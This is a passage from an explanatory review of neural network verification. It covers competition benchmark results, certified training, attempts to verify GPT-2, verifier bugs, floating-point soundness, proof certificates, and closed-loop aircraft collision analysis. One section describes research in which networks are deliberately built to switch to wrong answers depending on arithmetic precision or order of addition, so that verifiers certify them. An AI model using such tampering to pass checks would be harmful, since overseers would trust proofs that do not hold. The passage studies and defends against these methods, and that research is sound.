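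These percentages depend heavily on which instances the organisers include. In 2026, 1,080 of them came from a single benchmark of very small text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Several image benchmarks, however, exclude images for which plain CROWN could already prove the property, so the share settled on those benchmarks is lower than it would be on randomly chosen images.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the 2026 benchmarks.

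| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | 6 | A measure of distance from the target state keeps falling | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
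| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | The image shows a vehicle at about the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

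α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 instances in 2026, one of which it answered wrongly. Of these, 190 came from five benchmarks on the local robustness of image classifiers. Progress on these benchmarks has been uneven. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN went from 129 settled instances in 2025 to 160 in 2026, out of 200 each time. On the vision transformers it went from 125 to 123.

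Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances. The benchmark's creators had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore miss unsound verifiers. ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so its vision transformer result needs independent confirmation.

Robustness is even harder to prove for a benchmark of traffic sign classifiers. Most of the weights in these networks can only be −1 or 1, and their activation function jumps from one of these values to the other. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances in 2025 and for 36 in 2026, but no tool proved robustness for any instance in either year.

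### What makes a network hard to verify

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG-16 instances. The number of parameters affects the memory and time each bound calculation takes, but other factors determine how many calculations a proof needs.

One is the number of unstable units, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the region. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built a tool, ReluSplitter, that increases this number without changing the function a network computes. To see how this is possible, take a unit whose weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. The unit is stable and outputs z. Two other units can replace it in this region, because

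z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

Both new units are unstable because z − 2 lies between −1 and 1. The network is barely larger, but a verifier may now have to consider cases that did not exist before. In the 2025 benchmark built with ReluSplitter, PyRAT settled only 35 per cent of the instances, though it had settled all but one of the ordinary ACAS Xu instances, some of which were used to build the benchmark.

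The number of inputs matters because a verifier can cut a region with few inputs into small boxes. This helps explain the good results on the road image generators, which have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The tools also settled all 32 instances in a benchmark of two-level lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters. Those networks have two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

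Allowing larger changes to the input usually leaves more units unstable. In one benchmark, where α,β-CROWN settled 99 of 100 instances, a camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. Proving such a property does not establish what happens when all 150,528 input values change at once, although other instances in the benchmark do cover that case.

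The architecture determines which functions a verifier has to approximate. Splitting a ReLU removes its approximation error, but attention in a transformer multiplies computed values by each other and uses exponentials. Splitting makes the approximation of these operations more accurate but never exact. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark were simplified to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers and label only about 60 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. The property allows each pixel value to change by only 1/255 of its range, or one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

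### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Certified training instead reduces a worst-case loss. For each training image, the program computes lower and upper bounds on every label's score over all images within a distance ε. It then calculates the loss using the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label.

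Suppose an image of a dog gets a dog score of 2.1 and a cat score of 1.1, so the network labels it correctly. If nearby images can have dog scores from 1.2 to 3.0 and cat scores from 0.5 to 1.8, the loss uses the worst case, 1.2 for dog and 1.8 for cat. Training therefore treats the image as misclassified and adjusts the weights to separate the two ranges. After enough of these adjustments, even simple bounds can prove many properties.

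Interval bounds are loose, so training on them alone restricts the network more than necessary. MTL-IBP therefore combines the loss computed from interval bounds with the ordinary loss on altered images found by an attack. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train six networks for the 2026 competition and tested each on 10,000 images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, "proved accuracy" is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the label.

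| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

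Good ordinary classifiers label more than 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but they are often larger than these networks, so certified training doesn't account for the whole gap in accuracy. Its effect on accuracy is clearer when the same standard network is trained for different values of ε. Raising ε from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered images from 83.5 to 57.2 per cent, and even then α,β-CROWN can prove robustness for only about a third of the images. A change of 8/255 per pixel is barely visible to a person.

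The first two rows also show that the verifier can limit the measured result. The wide network has higher accuracy but lower proved accuracy. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6. The wide network may therefore be more robust, and the verifier may be too slow to prove it. Across all six networks, 2,994 checks timed out, and these alone used about 35 days of computing time.

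### Turning a formula into a loss

Certified training mainly targets local robustness. For other properties, a program can translate the formula into a loss, an approach called property-driven training. One such translation, DL2, turns the comparison a ≤ b into max(a − b, 0), which is 0 if the comparison holds and otherwise equals the amount by which a exceeds b. When "and" joins two formulas, DL2 adds their losses.

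The trained network from the first section returns 10.853 for the input (10, 0), where its specification allows at most 10.1. The loss for this input is 0.753, and training would adjust the weights to reduce it.

A low loss does not prove that the network satisfies the property, because the program evaluates the loss at a limited number of inputs. If none of them fall in the small region where the network fails, the loss is 0 even though the property is false. Training can use an attack to search for inputs with a higher loss, but the attack can miss them too, so an engineer still has to run a verifier after training.

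A second difficulty is interpreting a loss above 0. DL2's designers proved that their loss is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the formula. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, consider this of little use, since the loss of a real network is never exactly 0. The theorem also doesn't explain why reducing the loss from 0.02 to 0.01 should bring the network closer to satisfying the formula.

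Part of the problem is how to translate "and". Suppose a formula has two parts, and a number measures how true each one is. The natural choice is to give the whole formula the smaller number, since both parts must hold. But then training improves only the part with the smaller number, even if the two are almost equal. Earlier work had proved that no translation can avoid this while also satisfying two ordinary laws of logic, that "A and A" is as true as A and that the grouping of several "and"s doesn't matter.

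Capucci and colleagues keep the second law and relax the first. In their quantitative linear logic, degrees of truth range from 0 (false) to infinity (true), and "a and b" has the degree

(a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p),

where p is a positive number that the user chooses. For a = 2 and b = 3, this gives 1.2 with p = 1 and about 1.997 with p = 10. As p grows, the result approaches the smaller number, 2, and the ordinary laws of logic return. For any finite p, improving either part improves the whole, so training can work on both. The price is that with p = 1, "A and A" has only half the degree of A.

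They proved that a loss built this way equals −ln(d), where d is the degree to which the specification holds. A loss of 0.69 therefore corresponds to a degree of about 0.5, and a smaller loss always means a higher degree. The theorem covers only specifications without quantifiers, so it does not show that a result on the training inputs holds for all inputs. Their paper contains no experiments. They cite a separate study in which none of the most popular translations reliably gave good verifier results when the loss was low. They describe that study's results for their own logic as very encouraging.

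### How this compares with language models

Companies generally do not publish the sizes of the most capable language models. Kimi K2, a model with downloadable weights that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition. The vision transformer is the better comparison because language models also use the transformer architecture.

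The competition does include a language benchmark, the text classifiers in the first table. Its creators used a language model to convert sentences into lists of numbers, and trained two small networks, each with 128 hidden units, to classify the lists. One network recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions. For each sentence, the creators generated rewordings and drew a box around the corresponding lists. The verifier checked whether the small network gives every point in the box the right label. A proof covers the small network but not the language model that produced the lists. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

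Researchers have begun to analyse complete language models, though only old and small ones. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the most likely next token of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, stays the same when the numbers representing the input text change by at most ε. The method uses an approximation with a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5 and ε = 0.002, it certified 54 per cent of 50 samples, but tests showed that some certificates at this setting were wrong. A factor of 2 removed every error the tests had found and reduced the share certified to 40 per cent. Because the factor was adjusted to fit test results, these certificates are weaker than the proofs in the competition.

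Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that verifiers cannot yet handle a full language model, and check GPT-2 one layer at a time. They study replacement networks, which researchers train to imitate part of a language model with units that are easier to interpret. For each layer, they bound how far the replacement's output can differ from the original when synonyms replace words in a sentence. The proven difference was below 1 for one replacement at layer 1 but grew in later layers, and attacks confirmed that the actual difference also grew. Training a replacement with bounds, as in certified training, reduced the proven difference at layer 6 by about 90 per cent.

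In these proofs, Ladner and Althoff construct a separate set of possible values at each layer, but they do not prove that every rewording of the sentence leads to values inside that set. Proving that would require passing a set of inputs through all the earlier attention layers, which current verifiers cannot do for a model of this size.

A property of everything a language model might write in response to any prompt cannot be verified by checking prompts one by one, because there are far too many. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification has to use sets of inputs with a structure that a program can exploit, such as all texts that match a given pattern.

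## Can a "verified" verdict be trusted on the machine that runs the model?

When a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, it has usually analyzed a function on the real numbers. The verdict can be wrong about the model in use for three reasons. The verifier may contain a programming error. Rounding in its own calculations may make a bound too tight. Or the verdict may be right about the real-valued function, but the deployed program computes something slightly different.

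### Bugs in verifiers

A "verified" verdict cannot be checked by running the network on one reported input, as a "violated" verdict can. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

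Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks to have known but hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a nearby point and trained the network to mislabel it, while training it to label correctly any points that an attack found. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks missed, including one attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples across 26 small networks. A verifier that reports "verified" for a region containing one of these counterexamples must have a bug.

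α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both did so for two networks with an average-pooling layer, which replaces patches of an image with their averages. Both tools calculate bounds with the same software library, and the library assumed that the patches lie side by side, with no overlaps or gaps. In the test networks they did not, so the bounds were wrong. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Because the two tools shared it, their agreement was no evidence that either was right. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for both vision transformers and for a network with tanh units. Its developers suspect the connection to the commercial optimiser Gurobi but have not found the exact cause. Zhou and colleagues found no false proofs from PyRAT or from Marabou's 2024 version.

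The competition now includes a benchmark of this kind. Kaulen and colleagues describe another, made by translating 100 random 3SAT formulas into networks with gadgets like those in the hardness proofs. The organisers know in advance which half of the formulas are satisfiable, so they know every correct answer.

### How rounding changes a sum

Computers usually store real numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision uses 32 bits and keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 10^8 + 1 rounds to 10^8. Therefore

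(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, but (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1.

In 64-bit double precision, both calculations give 1. Each unit of a neural network adds up many products, so its output can depend on the number format and the order of addition. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

The differences between real and floating-point arithmetic are usually tiny, but they can make a proved property false. Over the real numbers, the SoftSign activation function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x increases. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that in single precision it sometimes does. A proof over the real numbers that a SoftSign unit is monotone would therefore not hold for the program.

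### Rounding inside the verifier

Verifiers also calculate in floating point, and a network's designer can exploit this. In *Fooling a complete neural network verifier* (2021), Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks that caused numerical errors in a complete verifier's optimiser, so the verifier certified networks with hidden misbehaviour. When Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity repeated the attack on several verifiers in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), it fooled only tools that rely on such an optimiser, not those based on bound propagation.

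If a verifier always rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, the exact value stays between them, however many operations the calculation needs. The verdict is then reliable for the real-valued function, but not necessarily for the deployed program.

### The verified function and the deployed program

The verified network and the one that runs can differ before any rounding takes place. Developers usually export the trained network to ONNX, which has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence. An export can therefore change details such as how the network pads the edges of an image. If it does, a property proved for the exported file doesn't necessarily hold for the trained network.

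Even if the export is exact, the program rounds when it runs. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that rounding can invalidate robustness proofs. They found images that a complete verifier certified as robust even though the network, run in floating point, gave a nearby image a different label. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

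Szász and colleagues argue that the problem is more general. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can return. A sum of three numbers is enough to separate the two. Just above 16,777,216, which is 2^24, single precision can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose a unit adds 1, 1 and 16,777,216:

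- The verifier adds the two ones first and gets exactly 16,777,218. Nothing needs rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both this number.
- The deployed program starts with the large number. Adding 1 gives 16,777,217, which rounds back to 16,777,216. The same happens with the other 1, so the program returns 16,777,216.

The verifier's bounds contain the exact answer but not the answer the program computes. For a sum of constants, CROWN and similar methods do the same calculation as plain intervals, so they fail in the same way. Some verifiers widen every interval to allow for rounding, but a sum with more ones produces an error larger than the allowance.

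If the deployed program always adds in a known order, the verifier can use the same order, and its bounds will contain the program's result. Otherwise it has to allow for every possible order, and ten numbers can be added in more than 34 million ways. No simple rule identifies the order that gives the most extreme total. For example, adding the largest number first does not always give the smallest total. With 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25, it gives 16,777,222, while starting with the small numbers gives 16,777,220. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard, as a closely related problem is.

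### Networks that behave differently when deployed

To test real verifiers, Szász and colleagues altered a classifier of handwritten digits. They added a small part that switches the network between its normal answers and wrong ones, depending on the precision or the order of addition. The altered networks labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in normal mode and 0.11 per cent in wrong-answer mode. One of them, running in the PyTorch library on a GPU, was in normal mode when it received ten images at a time and in wrong-answer mode when it received them one by one.

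Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 images. A practically sound verifier should certify none of them, because each image's label can change with the environment. All ten configurations missed the switch that depends on precision. The researchers also built three networks that react to the order of addition. All ten configurations caught the easiest one, four caught a harder one, and none caught the hardest. The hardest network never switched in the eight environments they tried, so the failure that the verifiers missed there was possible but not observed.

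These networks were designed to mislead, so they don't show how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined this with a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had proved correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so its verdicts had no rounding errors. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the difference between two scores can change as the input changes. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 2 points, and this lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of distance. A change of size 0.3 can then reduce the lead by at most 1.5, so the label is safe.

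Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only for image changes between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. The usual tests for these networks allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3, and at those sizes his search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

Murray then altered the weights so that large constants entered the calculation and cancelled out. This left the exact function almost unchanged but magnified the rounding errors about a million times. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found another image within the allowed distance that the network labels differently. He also refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, for a similarly altered CIFAR-10 classifier. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true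 numbers may be higher.

Rounding therefore seems a small risk for a developer who trains a network normally and checks it at the usual distances. It matters much more when someone might have tampered with the network, because a proof in real arithmetic cannot detect tampering that exploits rounding.

### Proofs that a small program can check

One response to verifier bugs is to have the verifier produce a proof certificate, which is evidence for its answer that a much smaller program can check. A counterexample already serves as evidence for "violated", and a list of multipliers can serve as evidence for "verified". Another response would be to prove the whole verifier correct, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a mature tool, which is a large and complex library.

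Suppose a linear model computes the score x1 + 2·x2, neither input can exceed 1, and the score must stay below 4. A violation would have to satisfy three conditions:

1 − x1 ≥ 0, 1 − x2 ≥ 0, x1 + 2·x2 − 4 ≥ 0.

The certificate consists of the multipliers 1, 2 and 1. The checker multiplies each condition's left side by its number and adds the results:

1·(1 − x1) + 2·(1 − x2) + 1·(x1 + 2·x2 − 4) = −1.

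The variables cancel, and the sum is −1. If some input met all three conditions, the sum would add non-negative numbers with positive multipliers, so it could not be negative. Therefore, no such input exists.

The Farkas lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever such conditions contradict each other. The simplex method can produce them while it searches, and the check doesn't depend on how the solver found them. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the checking time grows only in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that d + 1 non-zero multipliers are always enough for d variables. The example here has two inputs and uses three multipliers.

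For a ReLU network, the certificate is a tree with a branch for each case that the solver considered. For example, the solver might search the maximum network from the first section for an output of at least 1.2. If unit 1 is active, the output is x1, so a violation needs 1 − x1 ≥ 0 and x1 − 1.2 ≥ 0. The left sides add up to −0.2, but their sum must be at least 0, which is a contradiction. If unit 1 is inactive, the same calculation works with x2. The checker confirms both sums and that the two branches cover every case.

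These trees can become extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced their average size by 37 to 82 per cent and the average checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, depending on the benchmark. Its method added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead proves the property for a smaller network that overestimates the original's possible outputs. Its certificate needs a second part to prove that the smaller network overestimates them. Any verifier, even one that produces no certificates, can do the initial search on the smaller network.

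### Proving the checker correct

The checker itself may be wrong. Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that used floating point, so it could make rounding errors too. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, 2024). They proved that the multipliers the checker accepts rule out every solution, and that splitting a ReLU covers all cases. They have not yet combined these results into one proof about the complete checker.

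The new checker gives more assurance but is much slower. On proofs from 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, it took about 106 seconds on average, compared with about 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the new checker easier to prove correct.

Checked certificates protect against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but they describe the network in exact arithmetic. So they would not reveal whether the network's answers change with the order in which the machine adds numbers.

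### Defining the network inside a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines neural networks directly in the proof assistant Lean, so that training, execution and proofs all use the same definition. Lean can interpret this definition with real numbers, with intervals, or with a bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic that includes rounding and overflow. Developers who train a network in Lean can verify it without exporting it to another format.

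TorchLean can run a network on a GPU for speed, but Lean does not prove that the GPU code matches the network's definition. Developers have to test this or state it as an assumption.

Bounds calculated in Lean were enough to prove 6 of 30 properties of digit classifiers, while an external program reported proofs of 13. George and colleagues do not count the external results as Lean proofs unless the Lean checker has replayed them. Even the 6 Lean proofs depend on the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which was used for speed but which Lean's core cannot reason about. The bit-by-bit model avoids this dependence but is very slow. One stage of refining a controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in Lean with this model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

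### Leaving a margin for rounding

Instead of reproducing every rounding step, a verifier can calculate a limit on their combined effect. Murray adds this limit to the Lipschitz check, which becomes

lead > L·ε + δ,

where L is the Lipschitz constant, ε is the allowed change and δ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead over the whole region. In the example with "dog" and "cat", the lead is 2 and L·ε is 1.5, so the image still passes if δ is below 0.5. A network altered to magnify its rounding errors has a large δ and fails. The new check rejected every certificate that his counterexamples had refuted.

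The margin removed few certificates on most of the networks he tested. It removed more for CIFAR-10, but he recovered most of them by also running the network in double precision and measuring the actual rounding errors. Each input takes milliseconds. In his comparison, the GPU version of ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing in single precision on four of the five image networks.

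Murray proved the theory in Rocq, another proof assistant. He developed the proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT and checked the definitions and theorem statements himself, since Rocq can check that a proof is valid but not that the theorem is the one he intended. The certifier he ran is a separate Python program, which he has not proved correct. The theory also assumes a particular rounding rule and activation functions that need no rounding, such as ReLU, so it does not cover sigmoid or tanh.

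### Verifying the machine's own arithmetic

A developer can also verify the deployed code itself. Some general software verifiers can reason about floating-point programs, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that earlier attempts to apply them to neural network code had mixed results.

Quantised networks are a simpler target because they can do most of their arithmetic with whole numbers. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available space. The product of two signed eight-bit numbers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 130,000 such products. Szász and colleagues suggest that fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as multiples of a small fixed unit, could make verification practically sound because its rounding errors can be bounded.

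If the deployed network is quantised, the verifier has to analyse that version, with the same rounding and overflow rules as the deployed program. A proof about the original network does not automatically apply to the quantised one, because storing the weights in eight bits can change the outputs far more than single-precision rounding does.

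## Does a verified property mean safe behaviour in the world?

Suppose a verifier has proved a formula about a neural network that steers an aircraft. To conclude that the aircraft will fly safely, an engineer also has to accept five premises:

1. The formula captures the requirement, so any network that satisfies it does what people wanted.
2. The formula's input set covers every input that will occur in use.
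3. The sensors deliver inputs that match the real situation.
4. The environment, including the aircraft itself and other traffic, behaves as the engineer modelled it.
5. The model running on the aircraft is the one that the verifier checked.

The verifier establishes none of these. If one is false, the proof can be correct and the aircraft can still crash.

### Formulas about one piece of advice

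ACAS Xu is designed to prevent collisions, but each of the ten formulas in its benchmark concerns a single piece of advice. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one of them as requiring that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if an intruding aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards the system's own aircraft. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the benchmark checks four of the formulas on all 45 networks and the other six on only one network each.

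The formula about an intruder ahead excludes only one bad answer in one kind of encounter, so a network can satisfy it and still cause a collision. The network might advise a turn that is too weak or towards the intruder, or it might reverse its advice a few seconds later.

A violated formula doesn't always mean danger, either. Another of the ten requires that "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) never get the highest score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The system gives the advice with the lowest score, so a violation means that the network ranks "clear of conflict" last in an encounter that probably needs no turn. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that 34 of the 45 networks violate this formula, and that one of them does so on at least 2.35 per cent of the inputs the formula covers. These failures may cause unnecessary turns, but the formula doesn't show whether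 any leads to a collision.

A formula can also miss the requirement because someone converted physical units into network inputs incorrectly.

### Inputs far from known examples

Ideally, a specification for an image classifier would cover exactly the images it will receive in use, a set researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases nobody can define this set mathematically, so specifications usually approximate it with small regions around the training images. Boetius and Leue object that these regions cover the input space only sparsely, and consider it highly likely that a network will receive inputs outside them.

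For a digit image with 784 pixels, a box that allows each pixel to change by 0.1 in either direction fills at most 0.2^784 of the input space, or about 1 part in 10^548. That number exaggerates the problem because most of the space is meaningless noise, but ordinary new photographs also fall outside the boxes. If the camera moves slightly and a sharp black-and-white edge shifts by one pixel, the pixels along the edge change by their full range. A robustness proof for the first photograph does not cover the second, where the network may compute a different linear function.

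A network can also be robustly wrong. Suppose it reads a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h, and a verifier proves that small changes to the image do not alter this label. The network then makes the same mistake on every image the proof covers. A person can write the correct label into the formula, but only for images that someone has already looked at.

When a model has few inputs, an engineer can avoid most of this problem by writing formulas that cover the full range of each input, as was possible for ACAS Xu. The engineer still has to choose ranges wide enough to include the encounters that will happen.

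### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

A network that steers an aircraft influences its own later inputs, because each turn changes where the aircraft will be when the network runs again. A closed-loop system consists of the model, the machine it controls and the environment that responds. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop for the same 45 early-prototype networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022).

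The assumptions were favourable. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. The system's own aircraft follows each instruction immediately, turning at exactly 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn or 3 for a strong one. The sensors make no errors. The system gives new advice every second, and a near-collision is counted if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

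Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near-collisions:

1. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then had finitely many possible inputs, so they could simply run it on each relevant one instead of analysing its units.
2. They divided all possible near-collisions into small groups, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
3. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
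4. They kept only the earlier positions from which the network would have given the advice that led to the near-collision.
5. They repeated the last two steps. If no earlier positions remained, that group could not occur. If the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, they had found the start of an unsafe encounter.

They then replayed the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the near-collision disappeared, they made the grid finer and tried again. They usually found a genuine near-collision in less than a minute.

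In one encounter, the system causes the near-collision. Its aircraft flies at 114 feet per second (about 125 km/h), and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If neither aircraft turned, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart, with the intruder on the right. Seven seconds into the encounter, the network orders a weak right turn. It keeps ordering right turns for 54 seconds, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

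Other encounters fail for different reasons:

- An intruder approaches at 1,113 feet per second. The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining the networks. Here the input set was too small for the speeds that the system had to handle.
- An intruder is almost directly behind. Both 180 and −180 degrees describe that direction, so a small movement makes the network's input jump from one end of its range to the other. The advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, and Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause. A robustness proof for a small interval around one of these numbers would not cover the other.

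The formulas that verifiers have proved for these networks remain true. But the formula about an intruder ahead does not cover one coming from behind, and a formula about a single piece of advice does not cover the combined effect of 54 successive turns.

Simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 in which their vertical separation was changing. The first set averaged about 17 near-collisions per batch and the second averaged 0.07. The system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in any of them, whereas the backward search found near-collisions at 882 and 964. Designers often judge such systems by whether they reduce the total number of near-collisions in simulation, but Bak and Tran warn that a system can reduce the total and still cause some that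 would not have happened without it.

Limiting the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second made it possible to prove that no near-collision occurs. The proof took about 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the system that rounds its inputs to the grid, so an operator who installed the networks without that step would be flying a different model from the one in the proof. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can create the same kind of mismatch.

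The near-collisions are stronger evidence against the networks because they happened under favourable assumptions, including perfect sensors and a predictable intruder. Those assumptions also weaken the proof, which doesn't cover wind, delayed turns or an intruder that manoeuvres.

### Calculating every state a system can reach

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards in time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the basic method. The verifier starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set containing every state the system could reach one time step later (and possibly some it could not), and repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps checked.

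The sets have to be larger than necessary because calculating them exactly is usually too hard, and each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Take a controller that steers a car back to the middle of its lane and removes half of the remaining offset x at each step:

x_next = x − x/2.

If the car starts within 1 metre of the middle, it is within 0.5 metres after one step. But a verifier that bounds the controller separately records only that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5, not how it depends on the car's position. Subtracting this range from the range of starting positions gives an offset of up to 1.5 metres. After ten steps, the true offset is less than a millimetre, while the calculated one is up to 58 metres.

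The shape of the sets causes another error, the wrapping effect. Suppose the possible positions form a square with 1-metre sides, the square turns 45 degrees at each step, and the verifier can store only upright boxes. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides of 1.41 metres. The verifier then turns that box and encloses it in a larger one. After ten steps its box has sides of 32 metres, although the real square has not grown. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) attributes to this effect the rapid growth of errors when a verifier simply chains an analysis of the network to an analysis of the machine.

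The system may still be safe if the tube touches an unsafe state, so Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett call this result inconclusive in *Closing the Loop* (2026). Their tool, CLIPPER, can treat several time steps as one calculation, which preserves the dependence of later states on earlier ones. It also splits sets that are too large, as branch and bound does for a single network.

In a test on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for closed-loop verifiers, CLIPPER proved six of the eight in which the system meets its specification, one more than the best of the five other tools tested. It failed on a quadrotor with 12 state variables and on a docking spacecraft with four. None of the problems lasted more than 50 time steps.

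### Safety without a time limit

A proof that covers 50 time steps is of limited use for a car that drives for hours. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit by starting from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each situation. Someone first uses a logic designed for physical systems to prove that any controller obeying the rule stays safe forever. A verifier then checks that the network obeys it.

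Their main example is a car that follows another. In a simplified version, the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the gap is p metres, and the car behind is closing at v metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop closing. It chooses an action once a second, and the envelope has two rules:

- Braking is always permitted.
- Holding the current speed is permitted only if the gap will still be at least v²/10 a second later.

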